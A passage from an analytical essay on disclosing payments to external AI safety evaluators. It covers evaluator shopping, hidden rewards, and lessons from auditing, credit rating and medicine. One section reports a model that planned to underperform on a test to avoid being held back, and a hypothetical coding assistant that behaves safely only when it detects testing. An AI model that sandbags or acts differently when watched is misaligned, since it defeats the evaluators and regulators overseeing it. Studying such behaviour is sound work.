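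Economists have also modelled payment disclosure itself, though for ratings in general and not for AI. In *Seller-paid Ratings* (Kovbasyuk, 2022), a seller pays a rater, who learns something about the product and then publishes a rating that buyers cannot verify. When payments are public, ratings can be precise and may even reveal everything the rater knows. When payments are private, the seller tends to pay more for high ratings, and in equilibrium the rater can convey only coarse grades. *Preliminary Credit Ratings and Contact Disclosure* (Ronchetti, 2017) notes that an earlier version of Kovbasyuk's paper favoured allowing fees that depend on the rating, as long as the parties disclose them.

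That recommendation conflicts with laws in Illinois and California, which ban payment tied to results. The recommendation makes sense if readers can see the whole incentive and correct for it. An AI regulator mostly could not, because it would also need to know about the evaluator's hopes of future contracts and better access. In the hundred-model example, a regulator learns very little from the reports even if it knows that payment is contingent.

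### What the size of the fee adds

The amount of a payment also helps a regulator interpret a report, because it limits how much work the evaluator can do. Suppose a small flat fee buys a test that catches only half of dangerous models. Of the 50 models sent to flat-fee evaluators, 36 safe and 5 dangerous ones now pass, so a model that passes has a 12.2% chance of being dangerous. The regulator learns little more from this pass than from one reported under contingent payment, even though the flat-fee evaluator has no stake in the result.

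Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this effect is large for hacking skills. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, varied the number of tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) a model could use on each task. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, estimated that the best models complete tasks 80% of the time when the tasks would take a human roughly 2 hours, if the limit is 2.5 million tokens, or 14 hours, if it is 50 million. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the limit reached at least 30 million tokens.

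An evaluator that stops a test at a low computing limit may honestly report that a model cannot do something it can do. AISI describes a score as a lower bound on capability if performance is still rising when the test stops. More computing doesn't help on every test, though, and on a healthcare benchmark every model's performance levelled off within its usual computing budget.

The fee is only a rough guide to any of this. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. At that average, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost around $10,000, which a modest contract could cover. Much of the rest of the fee presumably pays skilled people to design the tasks and work out why a model failed. A regulator would learn more from the token limit and the number of staff days than from the fee, and AISI already asks evaluators to report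 the limits they impose.

The size of a fee indicates how much effort an evaluator put into a test only when the fee is the evaluator's main source of funds for that test. METR charges developers nothing, so a regulator who judged its effort by the fee would underestimate it.

High fees are harder still to interpret. A developer might pay $600,000 because it wants an unusually deep test, or because evaluators don't like to lose a generous client. Even a payment with no conditions may buy some goodwill. In a laboratory experiment, Halliday and Lafky (2019, *Reciprocity through ratings*) found that modest side payments from sellers to raters had large effects on the ratings. Professional evaluators may behave better than laboratory subjects, but they also have more at stake.

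Suppose that half of all high fees buy a deep test, which passes only 5% of dangerous models and the usual 90% of safe ones. The other half buy goodwill, and those evaluators behave as if their pay were contingent. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 1.4% in the first case and 15.6% in the second. A regulator who knows only that the fee was high must put the chance at 9.2%, and should trust the report less than one from an evaluator on an ordinary flat fee.

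Records of the work help the regulator tell the two cases apart. If $600,000 paid for two testers over three weeks, it came to $20,000 per person per working day, and the regulator would want to know why. If it paid for eight people over twelve weeks, it came to $1,250, and much less of it could be a hidden reward.

### Reports that stay in the drawer

So far each model has gone to a single evaluator. A developer may also approach several and publish only the best result, a practice called evaluator shopping. Suppose that every developer sends its model to three flat-fee evaluators, who test it independently, and publishes one pass if it gets any. Each evaluator passes a dangerous model 20% of the time, so the chance that all three fail it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The other 49% of dangerous models get a pass that their developers can publish, as do nearly all safe models.

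| Passes out of three | Dangerous models (of 20) | Safe models (of 80) | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.2 | 58.3 | 0.3% |
| Two | 1.9 | 19.4 | 9.0% |
| One | 7.7 | 2.2 | 78.0% |
| At least one, number unknown | 9.8 | 79.9 | 10.9% |

Given the published pass, the model still has a 10.9% chance of being dangerous, about twice the 5.3% for a model that went to only one evaluator. No evaluator in this example is lenient or has a stake in the result. The regulator also cannot tell a model that three evaluators cleared from one that two of them failed, because the published pass may be the same.

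The 49% figure assumes that evaluators make mistakes independently, which is probably too pessimistic. If all three ran the same tests and made the same mistakes, the developer would gain nothing by shopping, and a dangerous model would still pass 20% of the time. But a regulator would then learn no more from three passes than from one. Real evaluators share some methods and staff backgrounds, so the actual rate should fall between 20% and 49%.

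Repeated attempts with one evaluator can have the same effect. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows that if every attempt has the same chance of producing a false certificate, the chance of getting at least one approaches certainty as attempts accumulate. If that chance is 5% per attempt, the cumulative chance passes one-half on the fourteenth attempt.

A real case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website since renamed Arena, which ranks models publicly by having users vote between answers from two anonymous models. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and found 27 unannounced Meta models competing shortly before the company released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's ranking for image tasks. The site did not require developers to make public every model they submitted, so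 Meta could compare the variants in private and choose which to put forward.

The highest of several noisy scores is on average higher than a typical one, even if all the models are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap and the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

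The two sides disagree much more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate from simulations that private testing can add about 100 points with 10 variants, but elsewhere they give about 50 points with 20 variants. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants differ. It puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta. They had no access to the hidden variants' scores. Their evidence shows that Meta could select among many results, but not how much it gained.

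Arena also argues that testing variants helps developers find their best model. That is a fair point about product development, but it doesn't excuse a developer that sends one finished model to three safety evaluators and hides two of the reports. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them, but it marks a score from before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A one-off safety report isn't updated with new results in this way, so a pass that came from luck stays on file.

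A disclosure rule that covered only published reports could mislead a regulator. The regulator would see one contract with a flat fee and put the chance of danger at 5.3% when the right figure was 10.9%. The rule therefore has to cover every engagement, including those that a developer abandons before there is a report. California's duty to report the extent of evaluators' involvement might cover abandoned engagements on a strict reading, but a developer could easily read it as excluding them.

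Suppose a developer pays two evaluators flat fees. The first leaves without reporting, and the second passes the model. If the first was about to fail the model, the chance that the model is dangerous is 31%. If it left for an innocent reason, such as a staff shortage, the chance is still 5.3%. The regulator therefore needs to know why the first evaluator stopped work, and it should ask the evaluator as well as the developer.

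In theory, the regulator might not need to demand the missing report. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models a bond issuer that can buy ratings from two agencies, both of which report truthfully. If investors know which agencies the issuer approached, they assume the worst about any rating it withholds, so it publishes them all. If the contacts are secret, investors cannot tell whether a single published rating is the only one or the better of two. Investors allow for this and get prices right on average, but they still finance some bad projects. Charging for every preliminary rating reduces this shopping but does not end it. Fees would probably deter an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars even less, because paying another evaluator would be trivial for it.

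The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in 2009 that issuers disclose preliminary credit ratings, but Sangiorgi and Spatt report that it never adopted the rule. The EU requires rating agencies to publish the names of all entities and debt instruments submitted for an initial review, even if no contract for a rating follows. The EU rule is a useful precedent because it places the duty on the agency, which has less reason than the issuer to conceal an unfavourable review.

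Disclosure may have a drawback. In Ronchetti's model, disclosure of contacts makes a rating agency issue favorable preliminary ratings more often, because investors judge it even on projects that never get a published rating. As a result, more good projects get funded, but so do more bad ones. Her agency earns a fee only if the client buys the official rating, so this result applies most directly to evaluators who offer a free first look in the hope of a contract. An evaluator paid a flat fee from the start has less to gain from encouraging the client. In another of her models, with two agencies, disclosure can lead each agency to rely on the other's effort.

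### Faults that have nothing to do with payment

A regulator who knows the terms of every engagement could still be badly wrong about a model, because an honest and well-funded evaluator can use a weak method. If a model behaves safely in all of 100 trials, the regulator can rule out only failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, according to a standard calculation that deVadoss uses. A model with a 2% failure rate could pass, and would then fail about 20,000 times in a million uses. To judge how much a pass shows, a regulator needs to know the number of trials and how the evaluator chose them. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to report their uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error.

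Limited access can make a pass as unreliable as a bad incentive can. Suppose that half of the dangerous models in the hundred-model example are dangerous only when connected to internal tools that the evaluator may not examine. A flat-fee evaluator would pass all of those and 20% of the other dangerous models, so 6 of its 10 dangerous models would pass. A model that passed would then have a 14.3% chance of being dangerous, close to the figure for contingent payment. The contract might describe the fee in full without mentioning the tools.

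A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. The paper reproduces written reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 Anthropic model, during a biology test. The model had been told that a high score would prevent its release. It first planned to give some wrong answers, then concluded that the test was probably about its honesty and submitted correct ones.

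In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a developer thinks its coding assistant is equally likely to be trustworthy or to insert security flaws on purpose in 1% of tasks. If the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real use, passing 1,000 tests reduces the odds that it is untrustworthy to less than 1 in 20,000. But if an untrustworthy assistant can always tell a test from real use, it will write secure code in every test. The assistant would then pass all 1,000 tests whether or not it was trustworthy, so the developer should still put the chance that it is untrustworthy at 50%.

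## How developers and evaluators respond to a disclosure rule

Developers and evaluators can also change their behaviour when they know that a regulator will see their contracts. Contracts signed before a disclosure rule exists are fairly reliable evidence of how evaluators are paid, because nobody wrote them for a regulator to read. If a regulator obtained these contracts and found that evaluators on contingent payment passed more dangerous models, it would have real evidence about those evaluators. But once the regulator starts to give less weight to every report written under a contract with a bonus clause, developers have a reason to drop the clause. The regulator then can't assume that reports written under the new flat-fee contracts are as reliable as those written under flat-fee contracts signed before the rule.

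Nobody appears to have measured how AI developers or evaluators respond to a rule requiring them to disclose evaluators' fees, which is unsurprising because none of the main AI laws in force contains one. Economists have modelled similar situations, mostly involving financial advisers and rating agencies. Their results apply to AI only to the extent that their assumptions hold there.

For the hundred invented models, the table shows what would happen if everyone affected by the rule reacted in the same way. The last row assumes that careful evaluators pass 10% of dangerous models instead of 20%.

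| Response to the rule | Models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous | Dangerous models that no evaluator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as before the rule) | 83 | 9 | 10.8% | 9 |
| Terms and behaviour both become neutral | 76 | 4 | 5.3% | 4 |
| Contracts change to a flat fee, behaviour stays the same | 83 | 9 | 10.8% | 9 |
| Developers that used contingent payment stop commissioning tests | 38 | 2 | 5.3% | 12 |
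| Terms become neutral and evaluators take more care | 74 | 2 | 2.7% | 2 |

### Changing the terms for real

In the second row, developers drop the bonus and evaluators stop favouring them. Developers would do this only if a visible bonus cost them something. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, explain how it could. In their model, two firms each pay an adviser a commission when a customer buys their product. The adviser knows more than the customer about which product is suitable, and the customer cannot see the commissions. The adviser wants the money but also cares about suitability, whether from fear of fines, concern for reputation or conscience. The adviser recommends product A if the probability that A is the more suitable one is at least

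q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w

Here f_A and f_B are the two commissions, and w measures how much the adviser cares about suitability. As a hypothetical example, if A pays $20 more than B and w is $100, the adviser recommends A even when A has only a 40% chance of being the better choice.

Disclosure lowers both commissions in this model. A firm that raises a secret commission gains sales without cutting its price. If the customer can see the commission, a higher one makes the recommendation less convincing, so the customer will pay less for the product. This result depends on the customer drawing the right conclusion from the commissions and on the firms revealing every incentive they give.

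In AI, the regulator would have to respond to a disclosed bonus as a customer would. Offering the bonus hurts a developer if the regulator then holds the model back or examines it more closely. But most current laws require reports, not permission to release, so much of the pressure would have to come from customers, insurers and the press. If none of them reacts, the developer can disclose the bonus and keep paying it.

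Inderst and Ottaviani's conclusions about welfare apply less well to AI. When the two firms are equally efficient, their commissions cancel out and disclosure doesn't change the advice. When one firm has lower costs, disclosure reduces its commission more than its rival's, so it loses sales. This shift is harmful if the adviser already cared a lot about suitability. Both results depend on rival firms paying the same adviser, but a safety evaluator usually has one client per model, and no rival firm pays it to fail the model.

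### Moving the reward elsewhere

Suppose a developer used to pay an evaluator $400,000, plus $100,000 if the model passed. After the rule takes effect, it pays a flat $400,000 and, if it likes the report, hires the same evaluator a few months later to run a $100,000 training course. The evaluation contract now truthfully states a flat fee. The developer could also replace the bonus without paying anything, by moving the evaluator to a higher access tier.

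If every contingent contract changes in this way and evaluators behave as before, a model that passes still has a 10.8% chance of being dangerous. A regulator that takes the contracts at face value puts the chance at 5.3%, so it expects about four dangerous models among the 83 that pass, when there are nine.

This regulator is worse off than it was without the rule. If it still clears only models with less than a 10% chance of being dangerous, it now clears all 83, whereas before the rule it held them all back. A regulator that suspected what had happened would return to its estimate of 10.8%, and would at least know that it had gained nothing from the rule. It is also possible that only some of the contingent contracts really changed. If half did and the other half changed only on paper, the estimate should be 8.2%, but the regulator could not work this out from the contracts.

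Pass rates could give a regulator some indication of whether evaluators had really become neutral. Before the rule, the evaluators on contingent payment passed 45 of their 50 models. If they had become neutral, they should now pass about 38. A regulator that sees them still passing 45 has good reason to ask questions, provided it recorded each evaluator's payment terms before the rule took effect. With ten models instead of fifty, the expected difference is between one and two passes, which could easily be due to chance. Developers might also say, perhaps correctly, that their models had become safer.

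Inderst and Ottaviani acknowledge that firms have many ways around a disclosure rule. They mention "soft" commissions in financial services, such as payment for research, reimbursed expenses and training courses at expensive resorts. They also describe AstraZeneca's settlement with the US Justice Department. The drug company had paid doctors to write articles, advise on marketing at resorts and give promotional lectures. None of these payments explicitly depended on prescriptions, but the department contended that they were meant to induce doctors to prescribe its drug Seroquel. Inderst and Ottaviani expect their results to extend to unconditional gifts when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, but they leave the formal analysis to later work. Repeated dealing is probably the most important case in AI evaluation, where a few developers hire from a small group of evaluators year after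 year.

Even a flat fee with no undisclosed payments doesn't guarantee a neutral test. In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu (2026) model a client who hires an intermediary to produce evidence for a decision maker, with AI auditors as one example. The client cannot see how thoroughly the intermediary tests, and can base payment only on what the decision maker does. If the intermediary values the possible outcomes exactly as the client does, a flat fee is enough to get the client's preferred test.

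An evaluator that expects to work with a developer for years may come to value outcomes much as the developer does. It could then choose a test that suits the developer without being paid a bonus, and the disclosure form would correctly show a flat fee. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues assume that the intermediary cannot alter or suppress the evidence once it exists, so bias can enter only through the choice of test. AI evaluators have more room for bias, particularly when the developer must approve what they publish.

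### Commissioning fewer tests

A developer that dislikes the rule can stop hiring outside evaluators where the law allows it. In the table's fourth row, the developers that used contingent payment do this. The remaining reports are more trustworthy on average, but the number of dangerous models without a failing report rises from nine to twelve, because the evaluators on contingent payment, though biased, had caught three of their ten dangerous models.

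A regulator could treat a missing test as a warning. If developers withdrew mainly the models they had doubts about, so that 15 of the 20 dangerous models were among the 50 untested ones, an untested model would have a 30% chance of being dangerous. A developer with a safe model would then want a test to distinguish it from the untested ones. But this works only if outsiders can tell which models went untested and penalise their developers.

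Some of the evaluations lost to a disclosure rule would have added little. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model of bond ratings, issuers can hide a bad second rating, so buying one is worth more to them than to investors, and they buy too many. When investors can see which agencies an issuer approached, the issuer buys only one rating. Investors lose nothing, because Sangiorgi and Spatt assume that the agencies use equally good methods and that a second rating isn't worth its cost. AI evaluators are less interchangeable, since a biosecurity specialist and a team that tests a model's hacking skills examine different dangers, and dropping either leaves a gap in the testing.

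In the model, rating agencies gain from secrecy because it brings them extra business. AI evaluators may therefore have mixed feelings about a rule that makes every engagement visible, even if they would all prefer to be known for openness.

Sangiorgi and Spatt also point to an earlier model by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in which a disclosure rule can stop a seller from testing its product. Without the rule, buyers suspect that a seller that shows no result is hiding a bad one. With the rule, a seller that has no result can credibly say so, and it won't test if it prefers its buyers to be ignorant. The rule in the model covers results, whereas a payment rule covers contracts, but the two overlap if the payment rule includes engagements that ended without a report. A developer with nothing to declare could then show that no outsider had tested its model and so none had found fault with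 it.

A developer subject to an audit mandate can't respond to a disclosure rule by going without an auditor. The Illinois law will require large developers to have an auditor every year from 2028. A developer can still choose a lenient auditor and buy the narrowest audit that satisfies the law. The required audit covers procedures, not models, so if the same payment disclosures applied to mandatory audits and voluntary evaluations, a reluctant developer could keep the audit and drop the evaluations, leaving its models untested.

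Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring outside tests as well. A milder rule would require developers to state at every release whether an outsider tested the model and, if not, why. California's requirement to report the extent of evaluators' involvement already covers part of this.

### Working more carefully

Disclosure could also improve the tests. In the earlier hypothetical case, leniency stopped being profitable once the evaluator's chance of exposure passed 6%. If readers who know the terms check its reports more closely and raise that chance from 4% to 8%, honesty becomes more profitable. This is the most attractive argument for publishing the terms as well as filing them, because the evaluator's other clients, rivals and critics can all help check the reports. The argument fails if the main clients are developers who don't mind leniency.

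Inderst and Ottaviani find an effect in the opposite direction. In an extension of their model, the adviser can pay for better training before dealing with the firms. Better advice is worth more to customers, so the firms can raise their prices. Competition makes the firms pass the whole increase on to the adviser when commissions are secret, but they keep it when commissions are public, so the adviser invests less in training. This result assumes that rival firms compete for one adviser, so it probably has little direct application to AI. The general concern still applies, because an evaluator that earns the same flat fee for a mediocre test as for an excellent one needs some other reason to spend more on the test.

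In a separate paper on brokers' pay, Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) argue that commissions from product providers can motivate an adviser to learn which product suits a wary customer. A broker who is paid only on a sale has to find something the customer will buy. This defence of commissions doesn't apply to an AI evaluator who earns a bonus for a pass, because the bonus gives the evaluator no comparable reason to learn about failures.

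A careful evaluator might want to prove its care, for example by promising to pay a penalty if a model it passed later turned out to be dangerous. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies such promises between an adviser and the person who receives the advice. The promises can help, but if both sides make them at the same time, the two together can end up worse off than in any outcome they would have reached without promises. Someone must also establish the truth afterwards, and a dangerous model may go for years without causing the harm that would trigger the penalty.

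### Reading reports when the bias is known

Even if disclosure is complete and changes neither the payment nor the testing, it can make an expert's advice less informative. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare an expert whose bias the decision maker knows with one whose bias is hidden. The expert's claims are "cheap talk", meaning that the expert loses nothing by making them and the decision maker cannot verify them. In many cases, both the expert and the decision maker do better if the bias stays hidden.

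If a regulator knows that an evaluator leans towards leniency, it adds a little to every risk the evaluator reports. The evaluator expects this and understates the risk further, until the regulator can believe only broad categories such as "low" and "high". If the regulator doesn't know which way the evaluator leans, it has less reason to correct in either direction, so finer distinctions can remain believable. Disclosure reduces the regulator's information in this way only if the bias is fairly modest and, as *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) points out, the evaluator is perfectly informed.

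These assumptions mostly fail for AI evaluators. Hardly anyone doubts that any bias from a developer's payment favors the developer, although evaluators with philanthropic funding may have some incentive to sound alarmed. Evaluators are also far from perfectly informed, and people with access can check their logs and transcripts. Li and Madarász's warning fits best when an evaluator publishes only a conclusion, because readers then can't check it. Publishing more of the evidence would reduce this problem while still disclosing the payment.

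Li and Liu's own model, in a preliminary draft, is closer to AI testing. The expert may know nothing, and can withhold information but cannot lie. The decision maker doesn't know whether a silent expert is ignorant or hiding something. Disclosing the direction of the expert's bias makes silence more suspicious. Informed experts then reveal more, but the decision maker overreacts to the silence of experts who had nothing to report. Disclosure does net harm when the bias is small and the expert is seldom informed.

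An evaluator that reports insufficient evidence is in much the same position. If its contract shows that the developer pays it, a regulator may suspect it of hiding a failure when it only lacked access. But the resulting error can be small. Suppose a risk is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the expert's bias is 0.1, and there is an even chance that the expert is informed. Under Li and Liu's formula, the decision maker's estimate after silence is 0.50 if the expert is equally likely to lean either way, and 0.48 if the decision maker knows that the expert leans upwards. A regulator could tolerate an error of 0.02, and could reduce it by asking the evaluator what access it had.

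In *The Design and Price of Influence*, Boleslavsky and Kolb (2025) find another possible drawback of openness. In their setting, a client pays a monopolist intermediary to run a test that a decision maker will see, and the intermediary doesn't know which decision the client prefers. To earn the most from clients it cannot tell apart, the intermediary sells some of them a test other than the one they prefer, and this test can be more informative. If the intermediary knew the client's motives, the decision maker could lose that extra information. An AI evaluator already knows that a developer wants its model to pass, so a payment disclosure rule would reveal little to it about the developer's motives.

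The decision maker in all these models depends on other people's evidence, but in a chapter of Bisceglia's *Three Essays in Industrial Organization* (2021), written with Salvatore Piccolo and Emanuele Tarantino, the authority can also investigate for itself. Two firms that want to merge hire an adviser to look for evidence that the merger will cut costs, and pay the adviser only if the competition authority approves the merger. When the contract is secret, the authority has to decide whether to investigate without knowing what the firms have promised the adviser. When it is public, the firms set the fee knowing that the authority will see it and adjust its own effort. Disclosure harms consumers if and only if information is easy enough to acquire. This is because the adviser needs an incentive to work, and the adviser and the authority would each rather leave the work to the other.

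This is the closest of the models to AI regulation, but two of its assumptions don't fit. The authority rejects a merger unless it sees good evidence, whereas developers can generally release an AI model unless someone objects. The adviser can also certify cost savings once it has found them, but no evaluator can certify that an AI model has no dangerous behaviour. It is harder to judge whether AI testing meets the condition that information is cheap, because automated tests can cost a few dollars a run but an investigation inside a developer's offices takes weeks of skilled work. As in the merger model, a disclosed contract can change how much a regulator tests, as well as how it reads the report.

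### What the rule must count as payment

A developer can avoid disclosing a reward only if the rule's definition of payment doesn't cover it. A rule limited to fees would miss nearly every other kind of reward. A better definition would cover anything of value that the developer, or anyone connected with it, gives, promises, withholds or withdraws in its dealings with the evaluator. It would treat the evaluator's parent company, its staff and their immediate families as part of the evaluator. It would also count major investors as connected with the developer, since a shareholder's donation could have the same effect as a fee.

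| Form of value | What the parties should report |
|---|---|
| Money | Amount and date of each instalment, and every condition attached to it |
| Computing credits and equipment | Quantity, list price, and whether the developer can cut them off |
| Access | What the evaluator receives for this test, and any wider access under discussion |
| Other work | Contracts for advice, training or research with any part of either group |
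| Equity, jobs and takeovers | Holdings, offers and talks, including those involving staff |
| Penalties | Refunds, termination rights and liability that could follow an unwelcome report |

The period a disclosure form covers matters as much as the list of payments it covers. The training course in the example above came months after the evaluation, so a form filed on the day of the report would not have included it. The Digital Services Act limits an auditor's other services for 12 months before and after an audit, and a payment rule could use the same window and require the form to be updated. The developer and the evaluator should file separately, because a side agreement is harder to hide when both would have to lie about it.

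It is hard to decide whether access counts as payment. If it does, every external evaluator, including METR, is paid, and the label no longer distinguishes between them. If it doesn't, developers can use access as an undisclosed reward. The regulator can avoid the problem by recording each form of value in a separate field and never totaling them. Access that the evaluator needs for the current test is ordinary, but the regulator should ask about an offer of deeper access made after the developer has read the report.

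The rule also has to define an evaluation. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that issuers and credit rating agencies have discretion over whether to call something a rating or a preliminary assessment. An AI developer could describe a failed test as a pilot or a consultation. The duty to disclose should therefore begin when an outsider first gets access to a model for testing, whatever the parties call the work. This would cover some harmless conversations and create paperwork for small nonprofits, so a short standard form and an exemption for trivial sums would be sensible.

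A disclosure rule cannot make the parties report an unspoken expectation, however its terms are defined. An evaluator may expect to lose the next contract if its report is unfavourable, even if the developer has made no promise or threat that could be disclosed. The regulator can still ask each developer to list its past evaluators, their main findings and whether it hired them again. If a developer rehired eight of ten evaluators after favourable reports and five of ten after unfavourable ones, the regulator would have grounds for suspicion. But a gap that size could easily be due to chance with so few evaluators, and most developers have not yet hired twenty.

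## Evidence from auditing, credit rating and medicine

Auditing, credit rating and medicine have thousands of cases, so a rehiring pattern that could be chance among ten or twenty AI evaluations would be clear there. All three fields have also tried disclosure as a remedy for conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is the one constant across otherwise very different policies. Its effects are hard to measure because regulators tend to impose it on a whole industry at once, often alongside other reforms.

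Nobody appears to have measured how AI regulators use disclosed payment terms. The evidence from other fields mostly concerns investors, patients and students. Journal reviewers are the group most like regulators, since they judge other people's technical work, and they responded to disclosure differently from the students.

### Audit fees

By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, and they sold both services to the same clients. An auditor who challenged a client's accounts could therefore risk losing a contract worth more than the audit. Cain's dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, responded that year with rules that made public how much each client paid its audit firm and for which services.

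The energy company Enron went bankrupt the next year, after admitting that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had neither corrected nor exposed the errors. Fee disclosure didn't prevent this failure, but the rule was new, and a single bankruptcy can't show how many bad audits the rule deterred.

The published fees let researchers compare companies that bought a lot of consulting from their auditor with companies that bought little. Accounting researchers have disagreed about whether the first group got worse audits, partly because they must infer audit quality from indirect signs, such as later corrections to the accounts. Even an agreed answer would be of limited use to an AI regulator, because it would show whether consulting income biases auditors but not whether publishing that income improved audits. Testing the effect of publication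 would require comparing audits from before and after the disclosure rule. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 soon added disclosure duties and restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients, so an improvement after 2002 could have come from either change.

Enron's bankers had a similar conflict. Enron paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees between 1986 and 2001. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed the company still recommended its shares. Because the fees were for underwriting, a record of what each analyst earned for each recommendation would not have included them. Major financial broadcasters responded by requiring analysts to disclose their conflicts on air.

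### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Under the issuer-pays model, the company that issues the bond chooses the agency and pays it, much as an AI developer hires an external evaluator. Agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites the agencies as a precedent for what can happen when evaluators depend on revenue from the companies they evaluate.

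Investors knew that issuers paid for ratings, and many relied on the ratings anyway. But they usually couldn't see which other agencies an issuer had approached, and in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model this secrecy makes rating shopping possible. For the same reason, an AI rule that merely confirmed that developers pay their evaluators would probably achieve little, and the details of the particular deal matter more.

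After the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC amended Rule 17g-5 to require anyone who arranges a complex security, such as a bundle of mortgages, to let other rating agencies see the information it gave the agency it pays. Those agencies can then publish their own ratings, which can reveal that the paid agency's rating was too generous.

This rule works through competition and does nothing about the fee, so its record cannot show whether disclosing fees works. Agencies also seem to have little incentive to use it, because an unhired agency bears the whole cost of the analysis, earns no fee, and may annoy a future client. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer that gives one evaluator access to a model to give other evaluators the same access. That would cost far more than sharing documents about a bond, because each extra evaluator needs computing power and secure access to an unreleased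 model.

Changing who pays would address the incentive more directly than disclosure, but Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because the evidence is still limited. The best-known field experiment, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, changed who paid the auditors but did not test disclosure.

### Payments to doctors

Open Payments is a public US database in which drug and device companies report what they give to doctors. A doctor who prescribes a company's drug after accepting its money is in a similar position to an evaluator who passes a client's model. Even if paid doctors prescribe more of the company's drugs, the payment may not be the cause, because companies have good reason to pay doctors who already like their products. Developers may likewise choose evaluators who already share their view of the risks. To measure the effect of publishing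 the payments, a researcher would need to compare doctors whose payments were public with similar doctors whose payments were not.

An experiment can avoid the selection problem, though it may not measure what a regulator cares about. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and Robertson, 2021) tested how written disclosure of doctors' industry ties affected 1,903 patients at a large US academic hospital, looking at their attendance at appointments, knowledge of the ties, and trust. None of these outcomes measures whether patients received better treatment. Patients may also fail to apply a disclosure to their own case. Cain cites research in which many people accepted that conflicts might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine that their own doctor was affected.

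Disclosure also depends on people complying. Cain cites a 2001 survey in which scientific articles disclosed less than 1% of their authors' conflicts. The survey is old and many journals have since tightened their rules, but an author who leaves a conflict-of-interest statement blank may still have a conflict.

### When advisers disclose a conflict

The effect of disclosure is much easier to isolate in a laboratory, where the experimenter can decide who discloses and knows the right answer. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, and Cain's dissertation gives the details.

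The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins worth between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds. The others, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for an estimator. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and their estimators knew this. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the experimenters either hid this from the estimators or printed it in bold under the advice.

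| Average, in dollars | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Advice given | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Gap between guess and advice | 3.61 | 5.17 | 7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
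| Adviser's pay per round | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates. When the conflict was disclosed, they exaggerated by $7.10. Estimators discounted the advice by $2.47 more after disclosure, a change that was not statistically significant, while the advice itself rose by $4.00. The estimators' errors grew by about 30%, which was significant. Their pay fell, but the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

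*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser expects the listener to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has warned the listener about a conflict of interest feels less guilty about misleading them. An AI evaluator that has declared its fee might similarly feel freer to give the developer the benefit of the doubt in its report.

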